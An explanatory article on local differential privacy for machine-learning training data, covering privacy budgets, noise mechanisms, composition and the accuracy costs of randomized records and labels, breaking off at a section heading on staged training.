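# Local differential privacy applied to training data: how added noise trades the privacy budget against model accuracy

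## How noise is added to data before training, and what epsilon measures

Local differential privacy protects personal data by adding random noise to each record before it leaves its owner. The collector receives only the noisy records, which are then used to train a model, such as a classifier that predicts loan defaults. A number called epsilon (ε), or the privacy budget, limits how much a noisy record can reveal about the true one. A smaller ε requires more noise, which hides the person better but leaves the model less to learn from.

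Survey researchers began randomizing answers to sensitive questions in 1965. The general mathematical definition, differential privacy, followed in 2006.

### The collector and the outsider

One risk to people whose records train a model is that the collector may misuse the records or lose them to a thief. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST since replaced by a final version, warns that a breach of the raw data nullifies any guarantee attached to the published results. Deleting names from the records gives limited protection. According to the draft, Latanya Sweeney matched "de-identified" medical records to a voter list by gender, zip code and birth date in 1997 and found the record of the governor of Massachusetts. Sweeney also found that those three details uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

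The other party is the outsider who queries the finished model or downloads its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have enough weights to retain details of individual records. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write that a trained model can be anything from a summary statistic to a copy of the original data, depending on how much it retains. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker studies how the model behaves on a record and guesses whether that record was in the training set. On one image benchmark, Brännvall and colleagues' attack identified 12.9% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records the model had never seen. Averages like this can hide the people most at risk. They cite an attack by other researchers that, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, recognised the most exposed record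 99.9% of the time, while the figure for the whole dataset was 4%.

### Central and local definitions

Central differential privacy deals only with the outsider. A trusted party holds the raw data and runs a randomized procedure M on it, for instance a noisy training algorithm. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

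Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data, and the inequality has to hold in both directions. Training must therefore be nearly as likely to produce any given model whether or not that person took part. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) uses a related comparison in its draft anonymisation guidelines, which treat an inference about someone as drawing on their records if it works only when those records are in the source data.

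The local definition applies the same inequality to a single record. A local randomizer R takes one value and returns a noisy one, and for any two values v and v′ that a person might hold,

Pr[R(v) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(v′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Linear Queries Estimation with Local Differential Privacy* (2018) uses this form. Some kinds of noise satisfy the definition only with the small extra term δ (delta), which the central definition can also include. Setting δ = 0 gives the "pure" guarantee. The local definition is demanding because it applies to "any two values". If the value is a salary, the lowest and highest permitted salaries must produce each possible report with similar probability. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) explains that the report is independent of the input at ε = 0 and that the randomizer is unconstrained at ε = ∞.

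According to OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a page from an open-source privacy project, central privacy requires complete trust in the party that holds the data, whereas local privacy works even if that party is hostile. A pure local guarantee also protects people from outsiders who see only the model, since a model computed from the noisy reports cannot reveal more about a person than that person's report does. A central guarantee does not protect people from the party that holds the data. Local privacy reduces accuracy more, because noise is added to every record, while a central curator could add noise once to the total.

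The standard central method for training neural networks with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example), and moves the weights along the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to that limit, so that no single example can shift the sum of the gradients by more than C. It then adds Gaussian noise, scaled in proportion to C, to the sum before updating the weights. Training reads the raw examples at every step, so the data collector sees all of them, and each step uses more of the privacy budget.

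### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the oldest local randomizer in 1965 for surveys on topics that people are reluctant to discuss honestly. He had respondents randomize their answers in secret, so that not even the interviewer would learn their true answers (*Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning*, 2018).

A common textbook version uses two coins. The respondent tosses the first coin out of sight and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses the second coin and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone whose true answer is yes then says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the same ratio holds for "no" with the roles swapped. Since e^ε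 must be at least as large as this ratio, the survey satisfies local differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

For any other ε, the respondent needs a biased coin. Under the rule in *Locally Differentially Private Minimum Finding* (2019), the respondent keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and flips it with probability 1/(1+e^ε). For ε = ln 3, these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.

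The collector can still estimate the share of the population whose true answer is "yes". If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers in the two-coin survey is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the estimated true share is therefore 30%, although nobody can tell which individual answers are true. The same procedure works on two-class labels in a training set.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

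Numbers such as ages or pixel values need a different randomizer. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the released value can change when the input changes in one permitted way. For a count of customers, the sensitivity is 1, because adding or removing one customer changes the count by one. For a single person's age in the local model, the sensitivity is the width of the permitted range, because the definition of local differential privacy applies to any two permitted ages.

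The Laplace mechanism works as follows:

1. Fix a range, say 0 to 100 years, and clip any value outside it. The sensitivity Δ is then 100.
2. Divide by the budget to get the noise scale, b = Δ/ε. At ε = 1 this is 100.
3. Draw noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero whose density falls off as e^(−|x|/b), and add it to the value.

The guarantee holds because moving the true value by at most Δ changes the density at any output by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), and Δ/b equals ε. In this example, half of all noise draws shift the age by more than 69 years, so a 40-year-old may well appear in the data as 130 or −50. By contrast, a central curator who publishes only a customer count at ε = 1 uses a scale of 1, and half the draws are smaller than 0.7 in magnitude.

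Engineers commonly add noise to training examples, a technique known as input perturbation, often simply to make models more robust. For the Laplace formula to give a finite ε, they must also clip the data to bound its sensitivity, however noisy the data look. The EDPB similarly notes that it is hard to determine whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent someone from linking records, because noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways.

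The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the bell curve. The classic formula, valid for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation to

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ₂ is the sensitivity measured as straight-line distance. Bell-curve noise cannot give a pure guarantee. Far out in the tail, the ratio between the densities for two different inputs grows without limit, so no single e^ε covers every output. The term δ absorbs those rare outputs.

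For records with many attributes, Gaussian noise can be smaller than Laplace noise. If a record has d attributes, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of the possible changes in all of them, which gives a sensitivity of d. Gaussian noise is scaled to the straight-line distance between records, which is at most √d. With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and one attribute, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 and Gaussian noise 9.7, so Laplace is better. With 100 attributes, the figures are 283 and 97 per attribute. Both are far larger than the attribute values themselves, which is the basic difficulty of randomizing whole records.

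A δ above zero also permits some bad mechanisms. Near and Darais describe a procedure that picks one person out of n and publishes that person's data without noise. This satisfies the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. The local counterpart is a randomizer that reveals the true value with probability δ and otherwise reports nothing. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and a million participants, it would expose about ten people. The Gaussian mechanism does not fail in this way, but the definition allows randomizers that do, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

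### Repeated noise and repeated training

Composition is the rule that, in the worst case, the ε values of several releases about the same record add up. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each, for a total of 1. In the local model, the rule applies to everything that one person sends. The definition in *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) therefore treats all the reports from one person as a single joint output that must meet the stated bound.

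Suppose the interviewer in the two-coin survey asks the same question nine times and the respondent tosses fresh coins each time. Each answer is correct with probability 3/4, but the majority of the nine is correct with probability 95%, so the respondent has lost most of the protection. The total privacy budget is 9 × ln 3, or about 9.9.

The other property, post-processing, means that no computation on an already randomized record can weaken its guarantee unless the computation goes back to the original. This holds because any event in the computation's output corresponds to some event in the noisy record, and the bound already covers every such event. Training is one such computation. If a collector holds records randomized once at ε = 1, the guarantee for each record remains ε = 1 even if the collector trains for a thousand epochs (full passes over the data), tries fifty network designs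 and publishes every resulting model. In DP-SGD, by contrast, each further epoch reads the raw data again and adds to the total privacy loss. Near and Darais note that newer variants of the definition allow tighter accounting than plain addition for such iterative algorithms, which slows the growth of the total but does not stop it.

Repeated training adds no privacy loss only if it reuses the same noisy copy of the data. Many training pipelines draw new noise for each example at every epoch, since this often helps the model generalise. If each draw satisfies ε = 1 and training runs for 50 epochs, simple composition gives ε = 50 for anyone who sees all the copies, and averaging them would remove much of the noise. The noise in the training set also does not cover testing the finished models on raw records from the same people to choose among them, because this is a separate use of the raw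 data.

### What a given epsilon means

The parameter ε limits how much an observer can learn about someone's record from a noisy report. Suppose the observer considers two possible values for the record. By Bayes' rule, seeing the report multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the report's probabilities under the two values. Local differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so an observer who starts with a 50% prior can reach a posterior probability of at most e^ε/(1+e^ε).

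The same cap limits how often the observer can guess correctly. If the two values are equally likely beforehand, every guessing strategy errs with probability at least 1/(1+e^ε), regardless of computing power. For pure ε the figures are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest posterior from a 50% prior | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 12% |
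| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Randomized response reaches these limits exactly. It keeps the true answer with the posterior probability given in the table and flips it with probability equal to the error rate. At ε = 8, it flips only about one answer in 3,000, so releasing its output for a yes-or-no secret is close to publishing the true answer.

How confident an observer can become depends heavily on the prior. An observer who initially sees a 1% chance that someone has a rare disease can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 36% at ε = 4 and 97% at ε = 8. If the secret is a whole record with millions of possible values, the prior for any one value is tiny, and even a large factor may leave it small. Defences of large ε start from this point. These figures are also upper bounds for the best possible observer seeing the most revealing output, and a particular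 mechanism may leak much less than its ε permits.

Under a pure ε guarantee, a membership inference attack can recognise members at a rate of at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit is 2.7% for ε = 1, 7.4% for ε = 2 and 55% for ε = 4. Brännvall and colleagues measured 12.9%, which, sampling error aside, rules out any pure guarantee below about ε = 2.6.

### The unit of privacy

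A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the *unit of privacy*, which NIST's glossary defines as the choice of definition for neighbouring datasets. The unit may be a person, a single record or event, or, in training data, something as small as a label, a word or a pixel.

OpenDP gives the example of a dataset of taxi trips in which one person may take up to ten. Suppose the noise on each trip satisfies ε = 0.8. Someone who starts out 50% sure where a single trip went can then become at most 69% sure. But the privacy loss adds up across ten trips by the same person, so the same noise gives ε = 8 per person, and the limit rises to 99.97% for questions about that person's travel as a whole. The higher limit matters to someone who visits a clinic regularly, because an observer can combine ten noisy records of the same destination. OpenDP also notes that, with ε held fixed, guaranteeing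 privacy per trip instead of per person lets the publisher use one tenth of the noise.

If a system keeps at most k records per person, a guarantee of ε per record becomes a guarantee of at most kε per person. Near and Darais point out that caps that reset every day or month are weaker because they leave habits exposed. A daily cap protects what someone did on a particular day but does little to protect what they do every day.

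Specialists also misread the unit of privacy. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a data release that stated its unit so confusingly that privacy researchers concluded the guarantee was weaker than claimed. The publishers had to clarify the statement. The 12 experts interviewed for the paper agreed that ε, δ and the unit of privacy are all vital to disclose.

### Official guidance and its limits

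*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in March 2025 as NIST Special Publication 800-226, is the main official reference. It sets no universal limit for ε. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the final text treats values below 1 as reasonable and notes that many deployments use values from 1 to 20, though the upper end of that range does not always give meaningful protection. They also report its caution that audits, which attack a system to measure its leakage, cannot prove that a guarantee holds. The 2023 draft made a stronger claim about low values, reporting a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong real-world privacy in most cases. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

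Near and Darais took a clearer position on the unit of privacy in the draft, calling it in many ways more important to real-world privacy than the value of ε. They recommended protecting all of a user's data by default and warned against directly comparing guarantees with different units. They gave a similar warning about δ. In their example, the same mechanism has ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, so a publisher could report a lower, better-looking ε just by choosing a looser δ. In *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) consider this way of reporting misleading enough that they propose replacing it, for machine learning, with a single number based on how hard it is to tell two overlapping bell curves apart.

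Experts disagree about how high ε may go. An earlier version of the interview study, *We Need a Standard* (2025), reports common values from 0.001 to 20. Five of the 12 experts regarded ε ≤ 4 as common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another accepted values up to 20 for data with many attributes. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether any ε other than 0 has a clear privacy interpretation. That criticism is fair for typical leakage, which ε alone does not determine, but it goes too far for the worst case, where the ceilings in the table are exact.

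*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the choice of neighbouring datasets deserves more scrutiny than the value of ε, and that nobody should accept a weaker trust model to get a small ε. The second point applies to the choice between central and local noise. A company that trains centrally with ε = 1 can advertise a smaller ε than one that collects locally randomized records at ε = 4, but the central guarantee offers no protection against the company itself, which holds the raw records.

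## What noisy records cost when estimating an average or a regression line

Local noise makes even a single average much less accurate, such as the mean of 10,000 people's numbers between −1 and 1. Training a larger model amounts to estimating many such averages, so the noise reduces accuracy there too.

### One average

With the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1, each person adds noise of scale 2, the width of the permitted range. A Laplace draw of scale b has a standard deviation of √2·b, here about 2.83, so the noise in a single report exceeds the whole range of the data. Much of it cancels when the collector averages the reports. The sum of n independent draws has a standard deviation √n times that of one draw, and dividing by n leaves an error of

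2.83 / √10,000 ≈ 0.028.

A trusted curator would compute the exact average and then add noise. Replacing one person's value moves the average by at most 2/10,000, so noise of scale 0.0002 is enough. Its standard deviation is about 0.0003, a hundredth of the local figure.

That factor of 100 is √n. The curator adds one draw of noise to the sum, while the participants add n draws, whose combined size is √n times as large. The gap widens as the dataset grows, reaching a factor of 1,000 for a million people. As n increases, the noise in the estimate falls as 1/√n for local collection and as 1/n for the curator. To match the curator's noise for 10,000 people, a local collector would need data from 100 million.

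The practical gap is smaller if the 10,000 people are a sample from a larger population, because the average then also has ordinary sampling error. For values spread evenly over the range, this error is about 0.006. The error from central noise is a twentieth of that and hardly matters, while the error from local noise is five times as large. Local noise raises the variance of each report from 1/3 to 8⅓, a factor of 25, so 10,000 noisy reports estimate the average about as precisely as 400 clean ones.

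Halving ε doubles the noise, so keeping the same accuracy takes four times as many people. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) prove a more general result in *What Can We Learn Privately?*. They show that, for small ε, a number of records proportional to 1/ε² is enough to estimate any bounded average to a given accuracy.

A better randomizer reduces the error slightly, by a constant factor, but leaves the factor of √n in place. Each person can round their value at random to −1 or 1, with probabilities that keep the expected value correct, and then apply randomized response to the result. After rescaling, the error at ε = 1 is at most 0.022.

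With real data, the analyst must also choose a range for the values. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, estimated the mean salary of 252,540 University of California employees, about $39,500, from random halves of the payroll. Fourteen people earned more than $1 million. A range wide enough to include them would have required adding enormous noise to every record, while a narrow one would have clipped the top salaries and biased the mean. Duchi and colleagues tried many clipping points, and the errors below are from those that turned out best.

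| ε | Average error in the mean salary |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $11,849 |
| 0.5 | $3,923 |
| 1 | $2,373 |
| 2 | $1,439 |
| No noise | $82 |

At ε = 1 the error is 6% of the mean, even with about 126,000 participants. When the data has long tails, the error also falls more slowly as more people take part. If the collector knows only that the variance is finite, halving the typical error takes about 16 times as many people under local privacy, compared with four times as many without it.

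### A hundred attributes

Training records usually hold many numbers. Suppose each person has 100 attributes, each between −1 and 1, and the collector wants the average of each. By composition, a total ε of 1 has to cover all 100 attributes.

If each person splits the budget equally, every attribute gets ε = 0.01. The noise scale rises to 200, and the error in each average rises to about 2.8. The collector would do better to guess zero without using the reports, because the data range from −1 to 1 and that guess can be off by at most 1.

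Giving every attribute its own ε of 1 brings the error back to 0.028 but raises the record's total ε to 100. A company could truthfully advertise this as "ε = 1 per attribute", even though the reports could shift an observer's odds by a factor of up to e^100, or about 10^43, which in the worst case gives no protection.

With a total ε of 1, the averages are more accurate if each person reports only one of the 100 attributes, picked at random, and uses the entire budget on it. The choice reveals nothing because it does not depend on the data. Each average now uses about 100 reports instead of 10,000, so its error is 2.83/√100, or about 0.28. Splitting the budget across d attributes multiplies the error by d, which is 100 here. Sampling one attribute per person instead divides the number of reports per average by d, which multiplies the error by only √d, or 10.

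An error of 0.28 is still large for values between −1 and 1. To reduce it to 0.028 with this method at ε = 1, the collector would need a million people. The collector could also reduce the error by using a larger privacy budget, which lets each person report more attributes. *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) analyses a scheme for ε above 1 in which each person reports about ε randomly chosen attributes at ε = 1 each. With a total ε of 10, the collector in the example would get about 1,000 reports per attribute and an error of 0.09.

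Duchi and colleagues obtain the same √d growth with a randomizer that reports on every attribute at once. It rounds each attribute at random to −1 or 1, as above, and then returns a random list of signs. With probability e^ε/(1+e^ε), the list agrees with the rounded record in at least half of the positions. Otherwise it agrees in at most half. All the privacy loss comes from the single noisy bit that determines which half of the possible lists the report is drawn from. The collector rescales the signs and averages them.

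They tested this randomizer on a dataset of 959,715 emergency-room visits, estimating what share of patients had used each of 27 drugs. The individual records were synthetic, built to match the real total for each drug. At ε = 0.5, the new randomizer's error was roughly a fifth of the error from splitting the budget and adding Laplace noise, and its worst run was more accurate than the best Laplace run. The two methods gave identical privacy guarantees, so a large error at a given ε may partly reflect a poor choice of randomizer.

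### A regression line

Noise with mean zero leaves an average correct in expectation, but it biases the coefficients of a model fitted to noisy inputs.

Take 10,000 people with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome y equal to 0.5x plus random scatter between −0.5 and 0.5. The least-squares slope of a line through the origin is the average of xy divided by the average of x². Now let each person add Laplace noise to x and report y unchanged. The average of xy stays correct in expectation, since the noise has mean zero and is independent of y. The average of x² does not, because squaring turns negative noise positive. It rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + 8/ε², where 8/ε² is the variance of the noise. The fitted slope is therefore the true slope multiplied by about

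(1/3) / (1/3 + 8/ε²).

| ε | Fitted slope as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 73% |

At ε = 1 the collector estimates a slope of about 0.02 instead of 0.5. The standard error is only about 0.0014, so the estimate looks precise. Collecting data from more people would shrink the standard error without bringing the estimate closer to 0.5.

The shrunken line is the best linear predictor if future inputs have the same noise. But it badly underestimates the differences between people if those inputs have no noise, and anyone who reads the slope as the strength of an effect will conclude that x hardly matters. Mean-zero noise in y alone would make the slope less precise without shrinking it.

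Since the noise distribution is public, the collector can correct the bias by subtracting 8/ε² from the average of the squared noisy inputs before dividing. This makes the variance of the slope much larger. At ε = 1 the average of the squares is about 8.33, and subtracting 8 leaves the correct 0.33. But with 10,000 people the average of the squares has a standard error of 0.18, mainly because of occasional very large Laplace draws. The corrected denominator can easily be half or one and a half times its true value, and it is sometimes close to zero or negative. A large-sample approximation puts the standard error of the corrected slope at 0.27, against 0.005 with clean inputs. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 2,900 times as many people. At ε = 8 the corrected slope has a standard error of only 0.008.

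The collector can do better by asking for the quantities that the formula needs. Each person computes x² and xy privately and adds Laplace noise to each, using half the budget for each number. At a total ε of 1, the standard error of the slope is then about 0.175. The denominator is also far more stable, because the collector no longer squares noisy values. The privacy guarantee now covers the outcome too, which the previous scheme left exposed. The drawback is that these reports are of little use for fitting anything except this line.

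This shortcut works because least squares depends on the data only through a few averages. Duchi and colleagues note that fitting most other models in the same family, such as logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, generally requires each person's exact inputs. They know of no efficient standard method for fitting these models to independently perturbed inputs and outcomes, so they recommend contacting people one at a time instead. Each person receives the current model, computes the gradient on their own record and returns a randomized version of that gradient, which the collector uses to update the model before contacting the next person.

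They tried this on 190,000 Chinese blog posts, of which censors had removed 90,000. The model predicted from the words in a post whether censors had removed it. The table gives the model's error rate on held-out posts.

| ε | 24 most common words | 458 most common words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| No noise | 35.0% | 25.6% |

Always guessing "not censored" would be wrong about 47% of the time, so the private models learned only a little. The additional words cut the error by more than nine percentage points without noise but brought no gain with it, because the information they added did not make up for the extra noise. Adding plain Laplace noise to the gradients was even worse, with a 50% error rate at ε = 1 for both vocabularies.

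### How much of the loss is unavoidable

A minimax lower bound is a level of error that no combination of randomizer and estimator can beat on every data distribution. For records of bounded length and ε up to 1, Duchi and colleagues show that local privacy reduces the effective sample size from n to about nε²/d. They obtain a similar reduction for logistic regression.

Duchi and Rogers extend the bound to every value of ε. For d yes-or-no attributes, the squared error summed over all the averages is at least a constant times

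(d/n) · d/min(ε, ε²),

until ε reaches d, after which the bound is simply d/n. The first factor is the usual error without privacy, and the second is the factor by which the required sample grows. For 10,000 people with 100 attributes, and ignoring constants, the effective sample is 25 at ε = 0.5, 100 at ε = 1, 1,000 at ε = 10 and 10,000 at ε = 100. Reporting one random attribute at ε = 1 also leaves 100 reports per attribute, so no cleverer randomizer can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound holds however many rounds of messages the collector and participants exchange, and allowing a very small δ does not change the rate.

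Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, explain the result by how much information a report can carry. A report with budget ε can convey roughly ε bits about the record, so if the collector needs d unrelated quantities, each person supplies information about only ε of them. For budgets below 1, the information falls faster, in proportion to ε².

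The main assumption in the proof by Duchi and Rogers is that the attributes are unrelated, meaning statistically independent, so learning one gives no information about another. In their counterexample, every record is a known pattern of plus and minus signs, and people differ only in whether their whole pattern is flipped. Each person then needs to randomize only one bit, however many attributes there are, so the extra factor of d disappears. Real attributes such as income, rent and credit limit fall somewhere between these extremes. A collector can exploit their correlations only by knowing or learning them. How to do so is a major open question, according to Duchi and Rogers.

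Bhowmick and colleagues write that adapting to easy problems is essentially impossible under local privacy when ε is small, although they accept that worst-case analysis, which bounds the error for the hardest distribution, can be too conservative for ordinary data. In an easy problem, most people's records barely affect the estimate, so a central curator can sometimes add less noise. A local randomizer has to hide the largest contribution that anyone could make, so everybody adds noise on that scale.

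Sparse problems, in which only a few attributes matter, show the difference clearly. Suppose at most one of the d averages differs from zero. Without privacy, the collector can find and estimate it even if d is exponentially larger than n, the number of people. Duchi and colleagues prove that if everyone reports once under a scheme fixed in advance, estimation at a small constant ε becomes impossible when d is as large as n. Duchi and Rogers show how to avoid most of this loss of accuracy when there are far more people than attributes. The collector uses half the participants to find the attribute that matters, then asks the other half about that attribute alone. The remaining penalty is a factor of 1/ε², which doesn't depend on d.

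### What a collector can learn in one round

A procedure is interactive if the question it asks a second group depends on the first group's answers. If people randomize their data once and hand it over, the procedure is non-interactive, whatever the collector later computes from the data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues worked out what each kind of procedure can learn, ignoring constants and moderate increases in sample size.

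Their main result is that a local method can learn exactly what someone could learn from approximate averages alone. Computer scientists call this kind of learning the statistical query model. The learner never sees a record and can only ask questions such as "what share of people are over 50 and have defaulted on a loan?", receiving answers with a small error. A local collector can obtain each answer by averaging noisy reports from a fresh group of people, so local methods can learn whatever this learner can.

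Conversely, a learner given only approximate averages can learn anything a local collector could, by simulating the reports. By the definition of local privacy, a report from a real person is at most e^ε times as likely as the same report from a made-up record. The learner can therefore generate reports from a made-up record and keep each one with a suitable probability, calculated from the approximate averages, so that the reports it keeps look as if they came from real people.

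Most standard algorithms pass this test because they can work from averages. Gradient descent, for example, needs only the average gradient. Parity is the classic exception. In a parity problem, the label records whether a hidden subset of yes-or-no attributes contains an odd or even number of yeses. The average answer to a question carries almost no information about the label unless the question involves exactly that subset, and with d attributes there are 2^d subsets to try. A central private learner needs a number of records roughly proportional to d/ε, while a local learner needs exponentially many. Parity rarely arises in practice, so this result mainly proves that local learning is strictly weaker than central learning.

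Kasiviswanathan and colleagues gave the first example of the limits on non-interactive learning, an artificial variant of parity that can be learned in two rounds with interaction but requires exponentially many records without it. *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (Daniely and Feldman, 2018) proved a similar gap for more ordinary tasks, learning linear separators, which classify records by a weighted sum of their attributes, and decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. It left open the easier case in which a wide margin separates the two classes. *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) showed that this case also requires exponentially many records in a single round, even to do modestly better than a coin toss. With interaction, the number of records grows only polynomially,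 and the number of rounds is about one over the margin squared, or on the order of 100 for a margin of 0.1.

Interaction helps because in many algorithms each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. The perceptron, a simple method for finding a linear separator, repeatedly uses the records that its current line misclassifies. A collector who must write every question in advance cannot know what those lines will be.

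To find the median of the salary data, Duchi and colleagues asked employees one at a time whether their salary was above or below the current guess, then moved the guess up or down according to the answer. Each employee answered only once, using randomized response at ε = 1, so the budget per person stayed at 1. The average distance between the final guess and the actual salaries was within $1 of the smallest possible. Taking the median of salaries with Laplace noise added was at least about six times worse on this measure.

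Interaction is slow, however, because the collector must wait for answers before sending the next question. Dagan and Feldman noted in 2019 that deployed local systems used a single round for this reason. Anyone who contributes to several rounds must also divide their privacy budget among them.

Several important tasks avoid the one-round limit. Least-squares regression remains feasible because it needs only a fixed set of averages, as in the example above. The same is true of principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which records vary. Large-margin classifiers can also be learned in one round if the collector has public, unlabelled examples of the inputs, since people then only need to answer questions about how their labels relate to those inputs. The lower bound also weakens quickly as ε grows, because Dagan and Feldman's formula divides the required number of records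 by e^(2ε). This divisor is about 7 at ε = 1 but almost 9 million at ε = 8, so the theorem gives only a weak bound for training on records with such a large budget.

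## Training on randomized class labels

Noise reduces accuracy much less when only one item in each record is secret. An advertising network, for example, already knows which ad it showed and on which page, but whether the viewer then bought the product is private. A survey researcher may know each respondent's age and region and ask only about income. The private item in these cases is the label, the value the model learns to predict. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* that developers can often leave a sensitive input out of a model, but they cannot do supervised training without labels.

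*Label differential privacy* treats the inputs as public and applies the usual bound to datasets that differ in a single label. It has a local version, in which people randomize their own labels, and a central one, in which the collector holds the true labels.

### Randomized response with many classes

With K classes, randomized response keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). Each of the other K − 1 labels has probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1), so the ratio between the two is exactly e^ε. The chance of keeping the true label falls quickly as the number of classes grows:

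| ε | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 86% | 36% |

A network can learn from such labels even when most of them are wrong, because the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class. At ε = 1, about 1,160 of the 5,000 cat pictures keep the label "cat" and about 427 get each of the nine wrong labels, so "cat" is still their most common label.

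More generally, if an input has true label j with probability η, its randomized label is j with probability

(1 + (e^ε − 1)·η) / (e^ε + K − 1).

The probability that a given label appears after randomization rises with η, the probability that it is the true label, so the most likely true label is also the most likely randomized one. A model that fits the noisy labels well therefore predicts the right class, whereas noise in the inputs of a regression flattens the fitted line. However, randomizing the labels shrinks the differences between classes. At ε = 1, the gap in probability between two classes falls to 15% of its original size with ten classes and to 1.7% with a hundred, so the network needs many more examples to detect it.

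*On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy lost by randomizing labels with the accuracy lost by randomizing whole records. In its worst-case analysis, local label noise with ε below 1 has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of records by ε². Randomizing whole records, unlike randomizing only the labels, also slows the rate at which error falls as the dataset grows. Under one typical set of the paper's assumptions, with ten input attributes, halving the avoidable error takes 64 times as many records with or without label noise, and about 2,000 times as many when the whole record is randomized. In the central model, protecting only the labels rather than whole records improves accuracy by no more than a constant factor.

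### Using a prior to rule out unlikely labels

Plain randomized response often reports labels that make no sense for the input, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, reduce this waste with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible labels that does not depend on the true one. Their algorithm, RRWithPrior, handles each label as follows:

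1. Rank the K labels by their prior probability.
2. For each k from 1 to K, add up the prior probabilities of the top k labels and multiply the sum by e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). The result is the chance that the reported label will be correct.
3. Choose the k with the highest result.
4. If the true label is among the top k, apply randomized response to those k labels. Otherwise, report one of them at random.

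Suppose the prior for a picture is 60% cat, 30% dog and 1.25% for each of eight other classes. At ε = 1, keeping only "cat" gives a correct report 60% of the time. Keeping cat and dog raises this to 66% (0.73 × 0.9), and keeping three labels lowers it to 53%. The algorithm therefore chooses k = 2, and its report is correct almost three times as often as under ten-way randomized response. The choice of k depends only on the prior, so it reveals nothing about the true label.

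Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other ε-private randomizer gives a higher chance of a correct report under the same prior. The privacy bound means that a randomizer that often reports "dog" for dogs must also report "dog" for cats at least e^(−ε) times as often. These false reports leave less probability for reporting "cat" for cats. Finding the best trade-off is a linear program, so the objective and constraints are linear and some corner of the permitted region is optimal. At every corner except the one where no label is ever reported correctly, the randomizer keeps each label in some set of size k with the same probability, e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and never reports the other labels correctly. For any k, the best set is the k labels with the highest prior probabilities, which is the set the algorithm uses.

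The proof concerns the share of correct labels, not the accuracy of the trained model. If the prior gives one label a probability of 90%, the algorithm at ε = 1 chooses k = 1 and always reports that label. The report is usually correct, but it does not depend on the person's true label.

### Training in stages

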